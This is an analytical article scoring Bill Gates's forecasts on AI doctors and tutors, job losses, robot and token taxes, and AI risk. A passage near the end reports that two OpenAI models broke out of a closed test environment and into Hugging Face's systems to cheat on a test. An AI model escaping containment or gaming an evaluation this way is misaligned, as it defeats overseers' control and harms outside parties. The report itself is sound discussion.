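Gates predicted that everyone would be able to get a great doctor's advice for free. He did not say that teaching and medicine would be gone as professions by 2035, and in November 2023 he had written that software "won't replace teachers". The headline writers' misreading was somewhat understandable, since free access to such advice would naturally make people ask why they still needed ordinary doctors.

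### AI as a doctor

The strongest evidence that AI can give great medical advice comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, did so 36% of the time. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

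The 33-point lead on typical emergencies is stronger evidence for Gates's forecast than the 47-point lead on the hardest cases. A generalist would normally send a patient with a very rare disease to a specialist, so the larger lead exaggerates what patients would gain.

Simulated cases show that AI reasons very well about a patient once the facts are written down, but they leave out a lot. Real patients forget symptoms, hide their drinking or describe pain badly, and someone has to examine them. A simulation can also stop at the diagnosis, but much of a doctor's work comes afterwards, when doctor and patient choose a treatment, keep to it, and change it if it fails.

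Evidence from real clinics is more modest, and some of it comes from Africa, where Gates expected AI to matter most. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned them of likely mistakes. Independent physicians judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The clinicians kept the final say. Gates had described a similar role for AI in 2023, making the health workers whom patients do see more productive.

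This help has reached few clinics so far. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary-care clinics by 2028. If the programme stays on schedule, it will finish well before Gates's deadline.

In a few places, AI has started to act without a doctor. Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 that lets AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for some long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Renewing a prescription is among the most routine things a doctor does, and the patient already has a diagnosis and a treatment, but it is still a medical decision.

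Patients may be slower to accept this than regulators. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Pew asked them weeks after ChatGPT came out, when few people had asked a chatbot about a symptom, so attitudes may well have changed since.

### Available, free, or a replacement?

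Good advice is already available to most people with an internet connection. In tutoring, AI has matched humans in at least one direct comparison. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an exam for applicants to US graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students with the AI tutor learned as much as those with a human tutor. This result doesn't easily carry over to less motivated children, and matching the tutors in one study doesn't show that AI can tutor as well as "any human ever could", the standard Gates set.

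Advice is also increasingly **free**, since the big chatbots have versions that cost nothing. But most people in sub-Saharan Africa are still offline, including many of those who never see a doctor. And even when a chatbot correctly suspects malaria, the patient still has to pay for the test and the drugs. Gates promised free advice, so these costs don't count against his prediction, though they make the advice less useful.

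There is little sign yet that AI is replacing teachers or doctors. In 2025 the Learning Policy Institute, an American research group, found that about one in eight US teaching posts was either vacant or held by someone not fully certified for it. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the US could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and the World Health Organization expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. These figures predate the strongest AI models and don't prove that AI could never do the work. But they mean that AI could do much of it before schools and hospitals ran out of jobs to fill.

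Gates said in 2023 that software would "never" teach or care for patients. He was already wrong if he meant individual tasks, because software taught the *StudentBench* students and now renews prescriptions in Utah, but he has been right so far if he meant the whole job, including keeping order in a class of 30 or examining a frightened child.

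## What did he say AI would do to jobs, working hours and human safety?

Gates expects AI to take over far more than tutoring and diagnosis. In August 2026 he said he would stake his reputation on AI being "very bad for the job market", according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). He had been thinking about lost jobs since at least 2017, but he started to treat losing control of AI as a near danger only in 2026.

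Only Gates's forecasts about work can turn out right or wrong. His other statements about it include proposals and musings about what a society might choose to do.

| Made | Statement | Kind | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Robots do warehouse work and driving | Forecast | February 2037 | Not yet due, on course |
| February 2017 | Governments should tax robots | Proposal | None | Cannot be scored |
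| November 2023, February 2025 | People might work only two or three days a week | Musing | None | Cannot be scored |
| January 2026 | AI's effect on the job market grows | Forecast | January 2031 | Not yet due, on course |
| August 2026 | AI takes on work in law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing | Forecast | August 2036 | Not yet due, on course |
| August 2026 | Far fewer jobs remain, unless policies change | Conditional forecast | August 2036 | Not yet due, unclear |
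| August 2026 | Robots begin to compete for some physical work | Forecast | December 2030 | Not yet due, unclear |
| August 2026 | Governments should tax tokens and reserve some work for people | Proposal | None | Cannot be scored |

### The robot tax and the shorter week

Gates proposed a robot tax in an interview with the news site Quartz in February 2017. He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so if a robot takes over, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). According to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, the tax was meant to slow automation, at least for a while, and fund other kinds of employment.

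Gates based the proposal on a forecast of job losses. He named warehouse work and driving among the jobs that robots would be doing within 20 years, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), which republished the interview. This is the Forum's summary, so his own wording may have been looser. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Warehouses are further behind, and Gates wrote in January 2026 that AI was "not quite there yet" for that work. The forecast is on course, with ten years left.

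He also told Quartz that machines would become able to replace people in various activities "all sort of at once". That idea is the core of his 2026 argument that workers who lose one kind of job will struggle to find another.

Gates has raised the possibility of a shorter working week, but his statements about it are not predictions that people will work less. He mused about a three-day week in November 2023 and about a week of two or three days in February 2025. In his annual letter of January 2026, he wrote that "we could reduce the work week" as AI made it possible to produce more with less labour. *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026) reproduces the text.

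The musings about a three-day week and the gloomy forecasts about jobs both start from machines doing work that people do now. If machines took over two-fifths of all work, everybody could work three days a week instead of five, or two in five workers could lose their jobs while the rest kept working five days. Employers have little reason to choose the shorter week, particularly if they must keep paying five days' wages, so it probably won't arrive without a change in policy.

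There is no sign yet of a three-day work week, which would be 24 hours at eight hours a day. Americans in private-sector jobs worked about 34 hours a week on average in 2025, almost the same as in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### The forecasts of 2026

In the January letter, Gates wrote that AI had already begun to affect employment, and he expected the effect to "grow over the next five years". The forecast is cautious, because almost any further loss of jobs to AI would satisfy it. He also allowed that the transition might take longer than he expected.

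His main example was programming. He wrote that AI made software developers "at least twice as efficient" but also made code cheaper, so customers would want more of it. If each developer produces twice as much, the number of developers falls only if demand for code less than doubles. He still thought AI was starting to disrupt demand for developers, and that phone support would follow once AI became more capable.

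Seven months later, Gates had dropped most of his caution. In the August essay, he predicted that AI would take on work in five fields "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations", and that without the right policies there would be "far fewer" jobs than today, as quoted in CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026). The jobs prediction has no date of its own, but it continues the first prediction, so it seems fair to give both the same ten years.

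The condition about policies makes this forecast hard to score. If governments do what he asks and most jobs survive, Gates could say the policies worked, and a critic could say the jobs were never at risk. He also gives no number for "far fewer". The United States lost about 6% of its jobs in the recession that began in 2007, and he presumably means more than that. He compared AI's effects to the Great Depression, when unemployment reached roughly 25%. He wrote that AI might not do as much damage, but that its effects would not "go away with an economic cycle".

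In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the August text, Gates wrote that smart robots "will begin to compete with people on some physical tasks" by the end of the decade, and gave construction and hospitality as examples. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, turned this into a likely shift to robots across both industries, which is a much bolder claim. Gates's written prediction would come true if robots became a serious alternative to workers on only a few tasks. He was less careful when he told GeekWire that robots able to do physical jobs were "only a couple of years" away.

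### Why he rejects the farm comparison

Gates has two main replies to the usual objection that people have heard such warnings before. When machines drove most Americans off the farm, their descendants found work in factories and offices, but that move took several generations, so few people had to change trades mid-life. It also created jobs that needed human thinking, which AI can now substitute for.

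The second reply is stronger. A fast transition is painful, but it ends, and the people it displaces eventually find other work. If AI can also do the new jobs, the displacement may not end. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Gates makes a related argument: AI will spread across the whole economy and leave no industry with much room for people who have lost their jobs in another. He adds in the essay that entry- and mid-level jobs are most at risk, while most of the new jobs will need skills that take many years to learn.

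At an Axios conference on 3 December 2026, Gates called AI "utterly and absolutely and completely and totally different" and said that comparisons with PCs, the internet or railways mislead people, according to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits* (2026).

Gates's case is strongest if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything. It's weaker for the years before that, when people still do some tasks better and cheaper machines can raise demand for those tasks. Gates accepts this for software engineering, where he expects smaller net job losses than elsewhere as long as people remain better at tasks such as design.

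### A tax on tokens and work for people only

In his August essay, Gates proposed extending the robot tax to AI through a charge on tokens. An American employer who hires someone pays payroll tax on the wages, but one who buys a robot can usually deduct the whole cost immediately. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he wrote. His tax would weaken that incentive and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net.

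Economists object that such a tax is inefficient because it makes firms avoid machines even where they do the job at lower real cost, so the country produces less than it could. To help displaced workers, a government could instead let firms automate and then tax the extra income. Gates concedes the inefficiency but replies that the critics ignore what work is worth to people beyond their wages, and that with innovation speeding up, "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency".

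That is a reasonable answer if the inefficiency stays small. It doesn't address an objection from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who supports taxing robots that replace workers but not taxing tokens. In *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026), Etzioni compares a token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because tokens measure effort, not how many workers are displaced. A research team might use billions of tokens to look for a new drug without putting anyone out of work, while a firm might need far fewer to close a call centre. Gates wants to spare uses such as medicine and education, but tokens look the same whatever they are used for, so officials would have to judge each use. Etzioni also warns that customers might switch to Chinese models to escape an American tax.

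Gates compares his newer idea, "Human Reserved," to a nature reserve, which a society could build on but chooses not to. Some work would stay with people permanently because a machine shouldn't do it, such as telling a patient that a disease is incurable. Other jobs would get temporary protection because the people in them can't realistically start again. For example, Gates says nobody can expect a 55-year-old construction worker to find elder care fulfilling. In teaching and mental health care, a person would stay in charge and use AI.

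Gates tried to work out how many jobs this could save. "In a very extreme form", he told Axios, 40% of jobs might initially go to people, "but that's as high as I can get". His calculations, which he did with Claude, relied on shorter workdays and earlier retirement, according to GeekWire. The 40% is an upper limit for one policy, so it doesn't mean he expects 60% of jobs to disappear.

Part of the idea is a forecast, since he wrote that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do" (quoted in The National, 2026). He gave no date and didn't say who would choose the jobs, or how a country would protect them if foreign competitors automated the same work. He told Axios the tax changes alone would be greater than any in his lifetime.

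In his December 2026 letter to Congress, he asked for retraining, better tracking of the job market, and tax rules that favour employment, according to Stan (2026) in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, adds that he wants lawmakers to consider reserving certain jobs, including teaching, for people.

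### What has happened to jobs so far

The best evidence for Gates concerns young workers. He wrote in August that their employment had fallen significantly in jobs that AI could easily take over, while their older colleagues had not suffered. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found the same pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using the payroll processor ADP's records for millions of American workers. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

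The 13% is a relative figure, and it includes people firms never hired as well as people who lost a job. The economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result. But a company that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and later stopped could still produce the same pattern. The timing is also a little suspicious, because the decline starts around the launch of ChatGPT, before many employers had reorganised work around it.

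Evidence from Denmark suggests otherwise. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their time. But the surveys were done in 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much paid work, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the AI that alarmed Gates in 2026.

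National figures don't show mass job losses either. US unemployment ranged from 4% to about 4.5% for most of 2025. In August 2026 Gates was still urging leaders to act "before unemployment rises sharply", and in December he told Congress that the effect was still relatively small but that waiting until it was much larger would be too late (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). A low unemployment rate can hide trouble among new graduates, because they are a small part of the workforce and some stay in education.

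The effect is small partly because many workplaces barely use AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

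These numbers fit two different futures. AI may spread through workplaces slowly, as PCs did over some 20 years, which would give people time to adjust. Or the job losses may still be to come, because three-quarters of businesses have not yet started using AI. Gates's ten-year forecast for five industries is on course because AI already does a lot of programming and some customer service. His forecast of far fewer jobs overall has little support in the data yet.

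### A distant danger, 2015 to 2023

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of a threat superintelligence would be, and he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the session the same day, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives his full answer. He predicted that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern.

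In another Reddit session in March 2016, Gates shifted his emphasis from the danger of the machines themselves to the danger of the people who control them, though he still said he shared the view of Musk and Hawking. He said that a few people controlling "a platform with extreme intelligence" creates dangers "in terms of power and eventually control" (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). He thought regulation was worth discussing but had seen no concrete proposal for it.

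ChatGPT's arrival did not at first make him think the danger was closer. In March 2023 he wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that the recent breakthroughs had not brought us substantially closer to strong AI, his term for AI that can learn any subject or task. In an ABC News interview that year he seemed to reject a pause in development, saying that "if you just pause the good guys" and everyone else carries on, "you're probably hurting yourself."

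By July he was arguing that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think", as quoted in the headline of *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023). The article describes him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. In the agents essay that November, he worried less about agents going rogue than about criminals using them. These views fit his 2015 timetable, in which criminals could misuse AI long before it was clever enough to be dangerous by itself.

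### What changed in 2026

In his January 2026 letter, Gates named misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market as two big challenges for the next decade. He thought a non-government group using open-source AI to design a bioweapon was a greater risk than a natural pandemic. He did not list losing control of AI as a challenge, though he wrote that AI would pass human levels without a plateau.

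In August he told GeekWire that people in the industry had for years described points at which they would stop and think hard: AI making it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, people becoming emotionally dependent on machines, large numbers of jobs disappearing, and developers losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. He had expected loss of control to be a problem for "many years from now", but no longer did.

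This seems premature on jobs, given that he told Congress in December that the effect so far was small. He had a stronger case on control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Pringle recounts the incident alongside the essay, though Gates didn't cite it. OpenAI thought the models were fixated on a narrow goal, which is quite different from seeking power, but they still escaped an environment built to contain them.

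Gates has changed his mind about timing, and by his own account his 2015 forecast failed because it was too slow. He had expected machines to do many jobs decades before they became intelligent enough to worry about. Eleven years later he is worried, and machines have not yet taken many jobs. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, but the test he set was intelligence "strong enough to be a concern".

He has also changed his mind about speed, telling Congress that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different." His view of a pause has changed less than it appears. In 2023 he objected to stopping only the responsible developers, and a global slowdown would meet that objection. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* reports that in 2026 he wrote that he would likely support "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally",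 but didn't expect one.

Gates says two products shocked him. "I did not expect that a statistical machine would essentially learn to read," he told GeekWire about ChatGPT, and he was stunned again when Claude Code wrote better code than people do. ChatGPT alone can't explain the change, because OpenAI's leaders demonstrated the technology at his house in 2022 and he stayed fairly calm for the next three years. Claude Code fits the dates better, because as late as mid-2025 he said that AI could not yet do the most complex programming and that people in the field disagreed about when it would (Fortune, 2025).

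Programming is also the subject on which he least needs other people's opinions. He relied on experts such as Greenblatt to judge whether developers could control advanced models, and Greenblatt's doubts alarmed him. He told GeekWire that the more he wrote of the essay, the more he felt that "we really need to get our act together here".

His policy demands have become much more specific since 2016. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their strongest models in the 30 days before release. Gates called the voluntary scheme "empty". In his December letter he asked Congress to make companies share safety evaluations before release, ban releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, and give regulators the power to enforce the rules.

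Most of Gates's newest warnings have no deadline. He told Axios in August that "on the current course and speed" there was a very high chance of a net negative outcome, but he gave no date. In December he made a prediction that is easier to check, saying that significant cyberattacks would make headlines every week in the coming years.
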